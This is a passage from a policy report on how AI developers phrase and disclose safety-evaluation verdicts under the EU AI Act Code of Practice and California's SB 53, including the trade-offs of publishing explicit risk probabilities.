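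Such checks are often impossible at present. The tool covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, but for 98.2% of its model-test pairs it has scores from only one organisation. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% limit. Some of these disagreements may be false, because the software identified the right test only 77.4% of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

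Developers also described their methods less well than outside evaluators did, though both did poorly. Among 180 pairings that both had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outside evaluators gave an average of 16.6%.

The tool doesn't assess whether a score is acceptable for safety, so it can improve the evidence around a verdict but can't replace the verdict. Its designers also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of good testing. About a dozen technical and policy people gave mostly positive feedback in interviews, and one thought the tool saved a huge amount of time. The interviews did not measure whether people drew more accurate conclusions, and the designers plan more systematic studies of users.

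### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers can sign a voluntary code and rely on it to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

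The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers to estimating the probability and severity of harm, but lets them choose the format. Its examples include the single word "moderate", the pair "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore write "unlikely" without saying what probability it stands for.

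The Code is much more specific about how developers must justify a conclusion. Their report to the EU's AI Office has to include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all relevant test results, with the elicitation methods and any human scores
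- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. It also has to allow for how accurate similar assessments have been, which few companies can know yet. The Code gives no formula for the margin, so two developers with the same results could choose very different margins.

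Members of the public may see little of this, and a journalist could have only one sentence of a verdict when the regulator has all eight parts. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy by one of the people involved in the drafting, commits developers to publish only summarised versions, and only "as necessary".

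California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also regulates disclosure more than wording. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not define "low" or "unlikely", or require developers to give a probability. In September 2026, when Stanford HAI published recommendations by Reich and Mulligan, the state was still taking advice on how to implement its transparency rules.

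Both laws may still discourage the worst wording. "No evidence" from a company that ran no tests could well be misleading under SB 53, and would be hard to justify to the AI Office. Neither law would clearly stop a company from writing "below threshold" about Model K.

### The costs of saying more

The 9% for Model K depends on guesses about the detection rate and the starting probability, though it looks like a measurement. Printing the range and the guesses beside it makes clear that it is an estimate. If staff have no basis for a rough guess, they would do better to publish the scores and say that they can't estimate the chance.

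Length is a more serious problem. The full statement about Model K is more than 20 times as long as "Model K is safe to release", and the STREAM reporting template is three pages long. A minister with only a minute will not read the template and may not read the whole statement. Extra detail can also confuse people, as it did in the trials where a margin of error made a plain warning harder to understand.

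Developers can reduce this problem by putting the probability, its range and the exact claim in the first sentence. Journalists will often quote only that sentence, so it has to make sense alone. The first sentence of the Model K verdict does, although a reader who stopped there would miss the dissenting reviewer and the low confidence.

More explicit wording also gives lawyers more evidence to use against the company. If a model helps someone make a weapon, they could cite a published 9% estimate as an admission that the company saw the danger, while "no evidence" leaves more room for argument. SB 53's good-faith exception should protect an honest estimate that turns out badly, but a victim could still sue on grounds outside that law.

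The EU Code gives developers a reason to list few conditions and word them loosely, because they have to update their report if one of those conditions comes true. A company that lists a score of 50% clearly has to update its report when a model reaches that score, whereas one that writes "a material change in capabilities" can argue about whether such a change has happened. Regulators would therefore have to push for more conditions and more precise wording.

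Some details could help attackers, such as the methods testers used to get past safeguards or the steps at which a model gave the most useful advice. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving these out, giving them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement about what it saw. This seems a good solution for elicitation methods, which most readers couldn't assess anyway. But the body needs enough time and expertise, and the UK AI Security Institute was unable to finish some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Security also doesn't justify leaving out most of a full verdict, because details such as a confidence interval or the fact that one reviewer in eight disagreed wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

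The hardest obstacle to clearer verdicts is that companies benefit from vague words, because nobody can later show that a phrase such as "below threshold" was badly calibrated. McCaslin and colleagues compare the problem with cases in other industries where companies hid or distorted safety evidence, such as Merck's obscuring of worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. They recommend that, before testing, a company tell an outside body which results would raise a model's risk rating. The company could still change its mind later, but only openly.

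Even a company that wants to be candid has a reason to hold back. If it publishes "9%" while a rival with a more dangerous model and weaker tests publishes "no evidence", the candid company will look like the reckless one. A common format would remove that disadvantage, but only if every developer had to use it. STREAM is voluntary, and the EU Code would still allow the rival to write "no evidence".
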